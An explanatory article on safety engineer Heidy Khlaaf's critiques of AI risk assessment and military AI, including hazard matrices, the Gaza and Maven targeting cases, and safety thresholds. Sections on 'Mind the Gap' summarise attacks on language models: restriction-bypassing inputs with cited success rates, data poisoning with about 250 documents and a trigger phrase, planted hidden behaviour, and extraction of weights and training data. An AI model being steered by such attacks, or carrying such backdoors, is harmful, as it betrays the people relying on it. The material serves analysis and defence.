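# Heidy Khlaaf's work on military AI and safety engineering

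## Who is Heidy Khlaaf, and what does a safety engineer mean by "safety"?

Heidy Khlaaf is a computer scientist and safety engineer, and the chief AI scientist of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group. She spent much of her earlier career auditing safety-critical software, whose failure can kill or injure people, in systems from drones to nuclear plants. She has since become a prominent critic of how AI companies define and test safety, especially when they sell their models to armed forces. She told Duval County Public Schools (2025) that she was surprised when TIME put her on its 2025 list of the hundred most influential people in AI, because she is "sort of a critic" of generative AI in safety-critical systems.

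Many critics of the AI industry study bias, labour or market power, and others fear that advanced AI will escape human control. Khlaaf's objections come from safety engineering, a field with regulators, written standards and decades of accident reports. She worked on one of OpenAI's early risk assessments before she became a critic, so she has tried to do some of what she now asks of AI companies, and she is frank in her papers about where it was hard.

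### From nuclear software to OpenAI

Khlaaf earned her doctorate in formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check that a program meets its specification, at University College London. According to the AI Now Institute, her later work included safety audits under IEC 61508, which covers electronic and programmable control systems in general, and DO-178C, which covers aircraft software. Such audits contribute to a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and environment.

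By April 2020 Khlaaf was at Adelard, a British safety consultancy, and had joined researchers from OpenAI and elsewhere in writing about how outsiders might check what AI companies say. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) asks developers to go beyond ethics principles, which are not binding, and make verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements open to evidence and argument. It compares this to air travel, where passengers trust an aircraft maker because of the laws, institutions and technical norms around it, rather than its publicity. Its recommendations include third-party auditing and red-teaming, in which people probe a system for ways to misuse it. Khlaaf was seventh of 59 authors, listed roughly by contribution, and the lead authors noted that the others did not necessarily endorse everything in the paper.

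Khlaaf was a senior systems safety engineer at OpenAI from late 2020 to mid-2021, according to The Verge's introduction to a podcast interview with her, which appears in AI Now Institute's *How AI safety took a backseat to military money*. TIME, in a July 2026 article on the institute's press list, calls her a former contractor. She had left by July 2021, when *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* listed her affiliation as the drone company Zipline and noted that she had done the work while at OpenAI.

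That paper introduced Codex, a GPT language model that OpenAI had trained further on public code from GitHub. A version of Codex powered the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 short programming problems when it had one attempt at each. Khlaaf assessed what harm such a model might do. Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues later published the method in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (2022).

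A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, and its risk combines how likely and how severe that harm is. In older industries, engineers begin a hazard analysis with a fair idea of what the machine can do and how it breaks. Nobody had that knowledge of Codex, so the team tested its abilities first. Codex handled relations between two or three variables but struggled with four or more. It did not write correct code in any of the tests for processes that run at the same time and must stay synchronized. The team then used these results to estimate how likely each hazard was. The capability tests informed the hazard analysis but did not replace it, a distinction that matters in Khlaaf's later disputes with the industry.

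The team based its scoring on MIL-STD-882E, the US Department of Defense's standard for system safety, and widened the severity categories to include harms such as discrimination and incitement. Each hazard receives a number for severity and a letter for likelihood. Together these form the hazard risk index, which determines what the organisation must do next.

| Likelihood | 1 Catastrophic | 2 Critical | 3 Major | 4 Minor |
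|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Frequent | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Acceptable with review |
| B Probable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Acceptable with review |
| C Occasional | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Undesirable | Acceptable |
| D Remote | Undesirable | Undesirable | Acceptable with review | Acceptable |
| E Improbable | Acceptable with review | Acceptable with review | Acceptable with review | Acceptable |

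"Unacceptable" means operations must stop and the problem must be fixed immediately, while "undesirable" means upper management decides whether to accept the risk. One sample entry concerns code that encodes bias, for instance by assuming that gender is binary. The team scored it 2B, proposed mitigations (usage policies, blocked completions, documentation and better-curated data), and re-scored it 2C, which is outside the "unacceptable" band. Another entry, about people who use the model to help build weapons or aerospace systems, went from 1E to 3E because of limits on how much code a user could generate. It is hard to see why such limits would make a weapon less deadly, and both scores fall in the same band anyway. Khlaaf and colleagues concede that it is still an open question how far any mitigation lowers the index, so the second score in each pair is also a judgement.

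Khlaaf then directed AI assurance at Trail of Bits, a New York security firm. There she led the cyber evaluations for the launch of the UK AI Safety Institute and disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw that let an eavesdropper recover a language model's responses from leaked memory on a graphics chip. In 2024 she moved to the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that researches AI policy with attention to the power of the companies behind the technology. The institute was founded in 2017 and has been independent since mid-2022. Foundations fund it, and it takes no donations from corporations, including technology companies.

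### Alignment as a requirement

Khlaaf gave the fullest statement of her method in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), written while she was at Trail of Bits. She complains there that AI researchers have borrowed terms from safety engineering and changed their meanings. Her first example is "safety" itself, which many of them equate with alignment.

Khlaaf distinguishes value alignment from safety. Value alignment means designing AI systems so that their goals and behaviour match human values. In ordinary engineering, a system requirement is a statement of what a system must do to satisfy somebody's intent or needs. Since intent and needs are subjective human values, she concludes that alignment is one kind of system requirement. Safety means preventing a system from harming people, the environment or assets, including harm it causes while doing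 exactly what its makers built it to do. For example, if the only requirement on a driverless car is to carry its passenger across town by the fastest route, the car can meet it even if it runs down a cyclist. The rule about keeping clear of cyclists has to come from a separate inquiry into what could go wrong.

Khlaaf argues that conflating alignment with safety has allowed AI developers to "abdicate safety" by showing only that a system does what it was intended to do. She does not consider alignment even a subset of safety.

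An alignment researcher could reply that human values include not running people over, so a system that shared those values would also be safe. Khlaaf anticipates this reply and answers that even a specification written to prevent harm needs a risk assessment and additional oversight, because complex systems at large scale do damage that their well-meaning designers did not foresee. Methodical readers of accident reports, and probably most engineers, would find this the right answer to a company that offers good intentions as proof of safety.

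Her criticism works less well against alignment research itself, because she counts as safety problems both the harm that results from an intent and the failures that occur in trying to meet it. A model that pursues something other than what its developers wanted is a failure of the second kind. She and her colleagues had also listed alignment among the sources of hazards in the Codex framework. Her narrower point is still hard to dispute, since proving that a system does what its makers want does not prove that it is safe. This applies most strongly to weapons, because a targeting system can do everything its owner wants and still kill bystanders.

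### Broken parts, bad designs and attackers

Khlaaf is just as particular about which methods AI developers should borrow. Some researchers had turned to failure modes and effects analysis, in which an engineer examines how each part of a machine could fail and what would result. The method suits hardware because parts fail at random. For example, radiation can damage a component, and manufacturers can measure the average time between such failures.

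Software does not wear out. If two threads of a program wrongly write to the same variable at the same moment, the flaw has been in the design from the start, and it will cause trouble whenever the same conditions return. Safety engineers call these failures systematic, and only a change to the design, its documentation or something similar removes them. Statistics on random breakdowns are therefore of little use in assessing software, and checking each part separately misses the failures that arise when sound parts interact badly.

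Makers of safety-critical software use more rigorous methods as the stakes rise, including mathematical proof, code analysis and comprehensive testing. This creates a difficulty for Khlaaf's own programme, because those techniques rely on the design determining the behaviour, and she writes that a machine-learning model's design determines only how it learns, not what it learns. Like other software, an AI model fails because of how people made it, but an engineer cannot find the causes by reading the design. She suggests extending the scrutiny to the data by systematically recording where it came from and what it contains.

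Security methods have a different drawback. They protect a system from the world, usually from attackers, whereas safety means protecting the world from the system. A model that nobody can hack may still give wrong diagnoses. Khlaaf therefore objects to using DREAD, a scheme for scoring security threats, to rank the social harms of AI. She also says such scores are subjective. But an attacker who manipulates a model can cause it to hurt someone, so she treats threats as one type of hazard and includes threat modelling in the wider safety assessment.

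### The operational design domain

Khlaaf herself points out that the Codex framework's list of hazard sources, with headings such as "application" and "system design", was too general to guide a systematic search. To fill this gap, she borrows the idea of an operational design domain, or ODD, from self-driving cars. An ODD is a written description of the conditions under which a system's designers mean it to work properly. A car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe on city roads or in a storm. Aviation authorities similarly certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements.

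Khlaaf says most audits of algorithms test general properties without any such description. The problem is worst with foundation models, which are general-purpose AI models that are trained on very large data sets and that people can adapt to many tasks. (Khlaaf wrote of "general multi-modal models" and named GPT-3 and Stable Diffusion among them.) She calls evaluating such models "intractable" without a stated domain, because they have so many applications and risks.

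Her version of the ODD has five categories. Application is the field of use, with seventeen examples, including conservation, human health and "Security and Defence". Users covers everyone who handles the system or is affected by it, including the people whose data trained it. This category also covers the purpose of the human in the loop, since developers often point to such a person without giving them a clear job. Vector is the route by which harm enters or spreads, such as training data, a sensor, the model's parameters or the interface. Protected characteristics are traits such as race, age, disability and language, which Khlaaf includes because AI harms fall disproportionately on protected groups. Assets are things the organisation must protect, such as data, computing power, staff and money.

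Assessors work through the combinations and ask what hazard each might produce, even where nobody perceives a risk. They use factors such as race and training data to look for hazards, whereas a driving domain uses factors such as rain and road type to define the conditions in which a car works. Khlaaf's categories make a good checklist, but a hospital that has completed it still has to write down which patients, camera and clinic the system can safely be used with.

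### A skin-cancer classifier, scored

Khlaaf's risk template has one completed row, for a neural network trained to recognise skin cancer. The hazard is that the training data do not properly represent some groups of people, and its source is the training of the model. The trigger is ordinary use of the classifier on non-white skin. The row lists the application as human health, the person involved as the end user, the vector as training data, the protected characteristic as race, and the asset as data. The likely effect is a false negative, in which the classifier labels a cancer benign or misses it. This can happen without a broken part or an attacker. Khlaaf scores the hazard 2B, for critical severity and probable frequency.

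Under the Codex paper's decision rules, 2B means the developer must stop and fix the problem at once. Khlaaf leaves the template's columns for mitigation and the new score empty, but she explains that the developer chooses actions that would lower the index, and these become safety requirements alongside the ordinary ones. For the classifier, the developer might collect images of the missing skin tones and measure accuracy separately for each group. The developer might instead narrow the tool's domain to exclude patients whom the data do not cover, though the Codex team counted denial of an important service as a harm in itself.

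The assessors then score the risk again. If the new images make missed cancers "occasional", the index falls to 2C, the same step that the Codex team recorded for biased code, and upper management may now accept the risk. Khlaaf's 2023 instruction is stricter. She wants the cycle to continue until all undesirable risk is gone, and 2C still counts as undesirable.

The severity score is also debatable. Her scale puts death in category 1, and a missed skin cancer can kill. If an assessor starts from 1B, the same improvement in likelihood lowers the risk only to 1C, which is still unacceptable. Whether the clinic may use the tool then depends on which of two adjacent severity categories the assessor chooses.

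### A model with millions of uses

The letter in the score, which rates probability, is less reliable than the number. Khlaaf calls the probability of failure in AI systems an open problem and leaves its estimation outside the scope of her paper. She also admits that it is hard to say what level of risk is tolerable when a model can fail in new and unpredictable ways. An assessor who writes "B" is therefore recording an opinion where an engineer would like a measured frequency. Khlaaf had criticized security scores as subjective, and the same criticism applies to her own index. Assessors can still use it to rank hazards by urgency, and in doing so they must commit to a view that others can challenge, but they cannot use it to show that a failure will happen less than once in a given number of uses.

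Khlaaf's employer, Trail of Bits, sounded more confident than she did in *We need a new way to measure AI security*, the post that launched its AI practice: "Applicable techniques already exist; they just need to be adapted." That is fair for finding hazards, but when it comes to showing that the remaining risk is small, it conflicts with Khlaaf's own admission that many of the techniques that build confidence in ordinary software do not transfer to machine learning, and that equivalents were still under development or did not exist.

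Khlaaf requires a separate risk assessment for each intended use, because the same flaw can have different consequences in a clinic and a newsroom. This is hard to do for a popular foundation model, which people put to millions of uses, most of which its developer never hears about. Nobody will assess them all, and Khlaaf does not ask for that. She thinks insisting on evaluating a general model for every conceivable task first goes against safety practice. Under her method, nobody can call a foundation model safe in general, but they can show that a particular use of it is acceptable. Someone who wants a summary of meeting notes can reasonably skip the assessment, while a hospital or an air force cannot, and such serious uses are few enough to assess one at a time.

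The rule works only if the organisation deploying the model can fill in the template, and often it cannot. The skin-cancer hazard lies in the training data, which a hospital renting access to another company's model usually cannot inspect. Khlaaf designed her ODD partly for such outside users, yet several of its entries require knowledge that only the developer has. If developers will not disclose it, the hospital has no grounds for calling the use safe.

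Some hazards also come from the model itself rather than from any intended use, such as the Codex team's entry on weapons. No hospital or bank would include that hazard in an operational design domain, because none intends such a use. The team rated it improbable because Codex could then handle only narrow, tightly specified tasks, and prescribed continuous testing in case that changed. Code-writing models can now do far more, so the hazard would need to be rated again. Someone has to test the whole model for such hazards before its uses are known, and Khlaaf's 2023 method gives little guidance on how to do that.

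## What does "Mind the Gap" say about commercial AI models in military targeting?

By 2024, governments and AI companies had a list of dangers to look for in a general-purpose model before anyone knew how it would be used, with weapons of mass destruction at the top. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argue that this list left out what armed forces were already doing with AI. Sarah Myers West is Khlaaf's colleague at the AI Now Institute, and Meredith Whittaker is at Signal, the encrypted messaging service.

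"Mind the Gap" argues that policymakers focused on one hypothetical danger and wrote rules that do nothing about military targeting. Meanwhile, commercial models absorb personal data that could be used to compile target lists, and armies that adopt these models give their enemies new ways to attack their systems. The paper concludes that it may be necessary to separate military AI and personal data from commercial foundation models.

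### Weapons of mass destruction and target lists

"Mind the Gap" says AI policy has focused mainly on the risk that a capable model might help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Policymakers have neglected the use of AI in intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance (ISTAR), the military work of finding and tracking targets. Khlaaf and colleagues say this use already affects whether civilians live or die.

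The main examples in "Mind the Gap" are three Israeli systems. Gospel sorts intelligence and suggests targets. An intelligence officer told the Associated Press that Lavender ranks people from 0 to 100 by how likely they are to be militants. According to the magazine +972, Where's Daddy alerted the army when a targeted man entered his family home. +972's sources said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians. One source spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was male, according to the extract in the AI Incident Database. The magazine also reported that the army would accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative. The Israeli military denies these reports, according to Newswav's *Artificial intelligence has brought a new way of war*. The British defence institute RUSI also urged caution in *Israel's Targeting AI*, because it thought even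 Israel's forces were unlikely to have AI as sophisticated and autonomous as the press described.

Khlaaf and colleagues concede that none of the three systems is a foundation model, but offer them as a precedent for what happens when an army acts on error-prone predictions about people. Their evidence on foundation models was thinner and came largely from sales material. Microsoft had pitched OpenAI's image generator DALL-E as a way to help Pentagon computers "see" the battlefield, and the contractor Primer Technologies advertised software that wrote targeting reports from public sources. This shows that companies wanted military customers, but in 2024 it did not show that anyone was choosing targets with a commercial language model.

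People who prioritize CBRN risks can cite Khlaaf's own risk index in their defense. Her Codex matrix rates a catastrophic hazard "undesirable" even when its likelihood is only "remote", and a pandemic could kill far more people than any targeting error. The developer also has to act before the first attack, since there may be no smaller accidents to learn from. The danger has also become less hypothetical. In May 2025, Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make CBRN weapons.

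Washington had paid some attention to military AI. The Pentagon revised its directive on autonomous weapons in 2023, and the White House issued a memorandum on AI in national security in the same month that *Mind the Gap* appeared. But the directive largely does not cover software that recommends targets to a person, so the charge of neglect is fairest for that kind of software.

### What a compute threshold can catch

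President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Engineers estimate the number of operations as C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in its training data. A model with a trillion parameters therefore exceeds the 10^26 threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. A small military model with a billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, needs about 6 × 10^21 operations, roughly 17,000 times fewer than that threshold.

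Khlaaf and colleagues object that computing power is a poor guide to ability, because developers have built much smaller models that perform as well as large ones. They also wrote that almost no existing model passed the threshold, but that is now out of date. The research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI used more than four times the threshold amount to train Grok 3, released in February 2025. President Trump had revoked the order by then, though California used the same threshold in its 2025 law on frontier models.

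The best case for thresholds comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Sastry, Heim and colleagues, which "Mind the Gap" cites. Regulators can measure computing power and detect large concentrations of it, and very few companies make the necessary chips. A regulator can therefore use a threshold to decide which models to examine first, even if it doesn't measure how dangerous they are. This is a reasonable defence of thresholds as a filter for the most capable models, but it doesn't help with ISTAR, where a small image classifier can put a family's house on a target list.

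*Mind the Gap* is less convincing on model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Governments worry about who can obtain them, but Khlaaf and colleagues call that debate "futile" because attackers can extract training data and parameters through ordinary access to a model. The studies they cite recovered much less than whole models. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models. Other studies recovered individual training images and passages of text.

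An adversary can also get around export controls by training a new model on an existing model's answers, but the copy costs money to make and usually falls short of the original. Someone who steals the weights gets the entire model, can run it without the owner seeing how it is used, and can remove its safeguards. Protecting weights is still worthwhile, even though it will not stop personal data from leaking through a model's answers.

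### Personal data in the model, and personal data fed to it

Developers train commercial models on scraped web pages and purchased data that contain personal information about millions of people. Khlaaf and colleagues see such models as "a link between commercial personal data and automated weapons' target lists" that adversaries could exploit as easily as the Pentagon could.

The extraction studies support the first part of this claim, since they show that models memorise some of their training data and can reveal it. "Mind the Gap" has weaker support for its further claim that nobody can reliably remove the data. It cites a study in which attackers reconstructed records that a model's owner had tried to delete. The clearest result in that study, subtitled *Simple Models are Vulnerable*, concerned linear regression, a statistical method far simpler than any language model. It is fair to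 say that no developer can guarantee removal, but the study does not prove that removal from a large model always fails.

A bigger problem is that an army may have little use for what a model has memorized from its training data. A targeting officer needs to know where someone is today and whom he has been calling, but what a language model has memorized is old, incomplete and mixed with fabrications. "Mind the Gap" itself gives an example that illustrates this, in which strangers were identified through smart glasses. A face-recognition service found web pages about the person, and a language model extracted the name and job from them. The model could have done that even if its training data contained nothing about the stranger.

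An intelligence agency can use a model in the same way on calls it has intercepted. Cleaning the training data would protect privacy and stop one kind of leak, but it would not prevent the most useful military application.

### Traceability and a separate military model

Attackers can craft inputs that get past a model's restrictions, corrupt the data it learns from, or plant behaviour that stays hidden until something triggers it. Khlaaf and colleagues argue that armies inherit all these weaknesses when they adapt a commercial model. They overstate when they write that attacks transferable across all existing foundation models are always possible. In the 2023 study they cite, by Zou and colleagues, attacks succeeded in about 88% of attempts on GPT-3.5 and about 2% on Claude 2.

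"Mind the Gap" makes a stronger case on traceability, which means documenting every component, data source and contributor throughout a system's development. Suppliers of safety-critical equipment have to do this so that buyers can check that nobody has tampered with it. The developer of a commercial model cannot do it for billions of web pages, or for all the contract workers who label data and score answers. Debates about human control usually concern the operator who approves a decision, but "Mind the Gap" points out that these workers can also sabotage a model or do their jobs badly. The US Navy's chief information officer had already advised against commercial models for operational use because of their "inherent security vulnerabilities".

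Khlaaf returned to the subject in March 2026, saying in PBS's *The Hidden Dangers of AI in Modern Warfare* that Anthropic had admitted about 250 documents were enough to change a model's behaviour. That number comes from a 2025 experiment in which researchers got models of up to 13 billion parameters to produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase. Changing a targeting recommendation would presumably be harder, but the number of documents needed barely rose with the size of the model, so a military buyer cannot rely on a larger model for protection.

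One answer is to build foundation models for military use alone. Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledge that such models would still make mistakes and could still leak their data to anyone able to observe their outputs. But the military would know who had supplied the data and labour, and an enemy could no longer rehearse attacks on a public version of the same model. Foundation models need an enormous amount of text, however, and an army that took it from the open web would again not know who had supplied its data. Separation makes most sense for small models built for one task from vetted data. Khlaaf told PBS that militaries should have kept improving models of this kind.

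The authors close with five recommendations for policymakers:

1. Treat personal information in training data as a national security risk, using existing data-protection rules as a starting point.
2. Require traceability for every military AI system, along with established secure development practices.
3. Assess whether military-only foundation models can be built without commercial sources, and whether they would be more accurate and keep intelligence safer.
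4. Restrict the flow of citizens' personal data to adversaries, and extend the restrictions to models trained on it. (A 2024 US order covered bulk data sales but not models.)
5. Protect human rights by limiting the purposes for which companies may collect personal data and pass it on for intelligence work, since governments can buy from data brokers what they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain.

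The second is the most useful because it applies to both commercial and military models, whether the personal data come from training or from a wiretap.

### Commercial models in Gaza

Four months after *Mind the Gap*, the Associated Press published the evidence on foundation models that the paper had lacked. In *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*, Mednick, Burke and Biesecker (2025) reported from internal company data that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology in March 2024 was nearly 200 times its level before the Hamas attack of October 2023. Khlaaf told them this was "the first confirmation we have gotten" of commercial AI models being used directly in warfare.

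According to the reporting, the military used those models a step before choosing targets. It used Microsoft's Azure cloud to transcribe, translate and search intercepted communications, and could then check the results against its own targeting systems. The personal data came from Israeli surveillance, so the case supports the warning about ISTAR in "Mind the Gap" but not the paper's theory about training data.

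An intelligence officer described two near misses to the Associated Press. The Arabic word for the grip on a grenade launcher's tube is also the word for "payment". A machine translation confused the two meanings, and the person checking it initially missed the error, which could have put people talking about money on target lists. The officer happened to be there and caught the error. He also found files that marked people as potential militants because of a spreadsheet titled "finals", which listed at least 1,000 students sitting an exam.

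In August 2026, in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, Khlaaf said of the translation error that a large language model had "added people to a targeting list", then noted that someone had caught it. The original report did not say which program made the error or that anyone was put on a list. The error is alarming enough without those details, because the official safeguard failed and someone caught the error by chance.

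The Israeli military told the AP that its AI tools produce more targets faster "but not at the expense of accuracy", and that they had often helped it minimise civilian casualties. It said an Arabic-speaking officer must review any translation used to identify a target. Nearly three months later, Microsoft said it had found no evidence that its technology was used to target or harm people in Gaza, Fortune reported. Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli intelligence unit in September 2025, after the Guardian reported that the unit was storing Palestinians' phone calls on Azure.

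### Maven and the school in Minab

The American counterpart is the Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir, which combines data from satellites, drones and intelligence reports to identify potential targets. Hudson (2026) writes in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* that the Pentagon made Maven a permanent programme in March 2026 and that it supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes in Iran. Summers (2026) writes in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that Maven ran Anthropic's Claude in that war. This meant a commercial language model was helping to generate and rank targets, which *Mind the Gap* had warned about.

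On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war, US missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission counted 157 dead and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Artificial Bureaucracy's *Kill Chain* puts the toll at 175 to 180 people, most of them girls.

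AI's role in the strike on an Iranian school is still disputed, and the Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late November. Bloomberg, citing officials involved, reported that Maven had recommended the site. According to a summary by Erfan (2026), the officials listed overreliance on AI as a cause alongside outdated satellite imagery, flawed intelligence and staffing cuts, though the summary's headline, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, mentions only AI. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played.

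If old imagery caused the error, a military-only model would have repeated it. The Minab strike is therefore weak evidence for or against separating military from commercial models, and much better evidence for keeping records. Khlaaf told PBS that nobody could tell whether the strike was deliberate, an intelligence failure, an AI error or some mixture.

In an earlier case, a US airstrike killed a 20-year-old student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, in February 2024. An official said at the time that AI had helped with the targeting, but the military now says it has "no way of knowing" whether it used AI in particular strikes, according to Newcastle University (2026). In Israel, intelligence reports to senior leaders did not show whether a finding came from an analyst or a machine, the NZ Herald reported.

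Khlaaf calls recording this "quite a trivial engineering feature", and she is surely right that software can label its own recommendations. *Mind the Gap* discusses a different kind of traceability, which concerns how people build a model rather than how officers use it. A military could document every source of training data and still be unable to explain Minab. Khlaaf also suggests that militaries use AI to evade accountability. The missing records are consistent with that, but carelessness could also explain them.

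### The person who approves the target

Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the US campaign, made the military case for AI in a message broadcast by Democracy Now!. He said AI sifts vast amounts of data in seconds, so leaders can decide faster than the enemy can react, and that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". A commander under missile attack has good reason to want that speed, and a faster search might also turn up evidence that a building is a school.

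Khlaaf doubts that the human decision matters much, because of automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a computer's recommendation without checking it against other evidence. She thinks this bias makes the line between an autonomous weapon and a system that only advises "superficial" in practice.

The planned pace of targeting illustrates her worry. According to Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*, 20 soldiers using Maven in a US exercise handled a targeting workload that had taken 2,000 people in 2003, and the army then set a goal of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. If the 20 divided those decisions equally and did nothing else, each would have 72 seconds per decision. That is enough time to notice an obvious mistake on the screen, but hardly enough to listen to a recording or find a newer photograph.

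Khlaaf told PBS that Maven's accuracy was as low as 30% in some situations and 50% on average, "not far from flipping a coin". Bloomberg had reported similar numbers in 2024 for recognising tanks, with Maven correct about 60% of the time, or under 30% in snow, compared with 84% for soldiers. The coin is a poor comparison because picking a tank out of a landscape is not a choice between two equally likely answers. The figures also describe image-recognition software, not Claude, so they are evidence that the system needed checking but not that a commercial language model made it worse.

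In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons. Khlaaf replied that a model too unreliable for those weapons is also too unreliable to advise on targets. This follows only if human review is worthless, because a person who catches most errors makes a fallible adviser tolerable. Villar (2026), in *Beyond Anthropic’s Red Line*, likewise questions whether human authorisation can be the central safeguard. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress in September that approval alone may not ensure control.

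The Israeli cases suggest that human review works when the reviewer examines the evidence behind an accusation, as the officer who found the exam list did. The man with 20 seconds per target was not doing that, and Tal Mimran, a former Israeli military lawyer, told the Associated Press that others might be afraid to contradict the machine and be wrong. Summers accepts that present oversight cannot work at machine speed, but wants allied governments to redesign it and agree in advance which judgments stay with people. That is better than giving up on human review, provided that the reviewer sees the original evidence and its date, has time to read it, and can refuse. Each of these conditions slows down a system that its makers market for its speed.

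Faster targeting could still be worth having if it killed fewer civilians. Palantir now stresses civilian protection in its marketing, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026). In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) analyzed early use of Maven in Somalia for the monitoring group Airwars. Civilian harm rose after the system arrived, and he found no evidence that AI had reduced it. The rise may have had other causes, but those who promise fewer deaths bear the burden of proof.

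## Does AI companies' safety testing lower the bar for military systems?

A promise that military AI will reduce deaths cannot be checked until someone decides how many errors are acceptable, and no legislature or regulator has done so. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that AI companies and "AI safety" organisations have set the limits themselves, citing an arms race with China and the danger of human extinction. They call this safety revisionism, the replacement of established safety methods and terms with weaker ones. They fear that armed forces will approve AI systems that do not meet the standards for other military equipment, and that civilian industries will then adopt the lower standards.

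### How safe is safe enough?

Khlaaf and Myers West take their model from nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on commercial reactors, helped pioneer probabilistic risk analysis, which estimates how often accidents will happen and how much harm they will do. He did not think calculation alone could settle how safe is safe enough. In his view, experts could measure a risk, but whether to accept it depended on public values, so in a democracy the expert's role ended with the measurement. He saw experts in decision-making posts as a sign of an autocratic society.

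Starr also contrasted two ways of counting harm. On an individual scale, one person disabled for a year is a greater loss than 365 people each disabled for a day. On a purely societal scale, only the total matters, so the two cases are equal. (Engineers now use "individual risk" for one person's yearly chance of death and "societal risk" for the probability of an accident that kills many.) He thought that autocracies and armed forces lean too far towards the societal scale, while democracies mix the two. Khlaaf and Myers West believe arms-race arguments are pushing American AI policy towards the societal scale, as in autocracies, because they excuse likely harm to particular soldiers and civilians for the sake of national advantage.

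Starr (1981), in *Risk Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, proposed an upper limit on acceptable risk of 10^-4 deaths per person per year, or 100 deaths a year among a million people, which he compared to the normal risks of daily life. He set designers a target of 10^-8, which the abstract equates with 0.1 deaths per million. This is wrong by a factor of ten, since 10^-8 × 1,000,000 = 0.01. Khlaaf and Myers West copied the mismatch into a footnote, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission repeated it in a 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. The exponent is probably right, because Solomon and Nelson (1982), in *An Evaluation of Alternative Safety Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, also list Starr's goal as 10^-8.

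In a study for the RAND Corporation, Solomon and Nelson compared about 90 proposed criteria and found little consensus. Equally plausible arguments led to numbers orders of magnitude apart. Solomon and Nelson thought the 10,000-fold gap between Starr's target and his limit might cancel the benefit of having a number.

The history is also more complicated than Khlaaf and Myers West suggest. According to the NRC, regulators licensed reactors for decades under a standard of "no undue risk" without directly saying how safe was safe enough. They relied on cautious assumptions, containment and distance from towns. Serious work on numerical goals began only after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. The NRC then held two workshops with industry, public interest groups and universities, published a draft for comment, and in 1983 adopted goals for a trial period. One was that a reactor should add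 no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of prompt death from accidents.

Starr, of the Electric Power Research Institute, argued in this debate that a plant owner's financial interest in protecting the plant may often be a stricter constraint than public safety. He trusted industrial self-interest more than Khlaaf does, but the process supports her main point because industry made proposals and a public body chose among them. A democratic regulator can also worry about catastrophes, as the NRC's advisory committee did in 1980 when it proposed giving extra weight to rare accidents that kill many people at once.

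The comparison also fits weapons poorly because of who bears the risk. Starr wanted to compensate people living near a reactor, who belonged to the society making the decision. The people most at risk from a targeting error usually live in another country and have no vote in the one attacking them. Khlaaf and Myers West say governments must decide "to whom safety is afforded" and under which law, but they do not answer these questions themselves or propose a number for AI. They expect agreement to take years or decades and want armed forces to keep their existing standards in the meantime.

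### One failure in ten

Khlaaf and Myers West include the table of safety integrity levels (SILs) as an example of a usable threshold. Each level limits how often a safety function may fail when it is needed in a dangerous situation.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 100,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 10,000 to 1,000 |
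| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 1,000 to 100 |
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 100 to 10 |

The risk reduction factor is one divided by the probability of failure. Suppose the pressure in a boiler rises dangerously ten times a year and a valve has to release it. A valve that fails one time in ten, the weakest performance in SIL 1, allows an average of one accident a year, and a valve that fails more often than that gets no SIL. A valve that fails once in 10,000 times, the weakest performance in SIL 4, allows an average of one accident every thousand years.

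Khlaaf and Myers West also warn that errors accumulate when one AI system feeds another. In Gaza, a mistranslated phone call could enter a system such as Lavender, and another algorithm could then estimate how many civilians a strike would affect. That algorithm counted mobile phones near the target, so it missed people whose phones were off and children who had none. Khlaaf and Myers West do not estimate the combined error, but if three independent stages are each right 90% of the time, all three are right about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729). For all three to be right 99% of the time, each stage would have to be right about 99.7% of the time.

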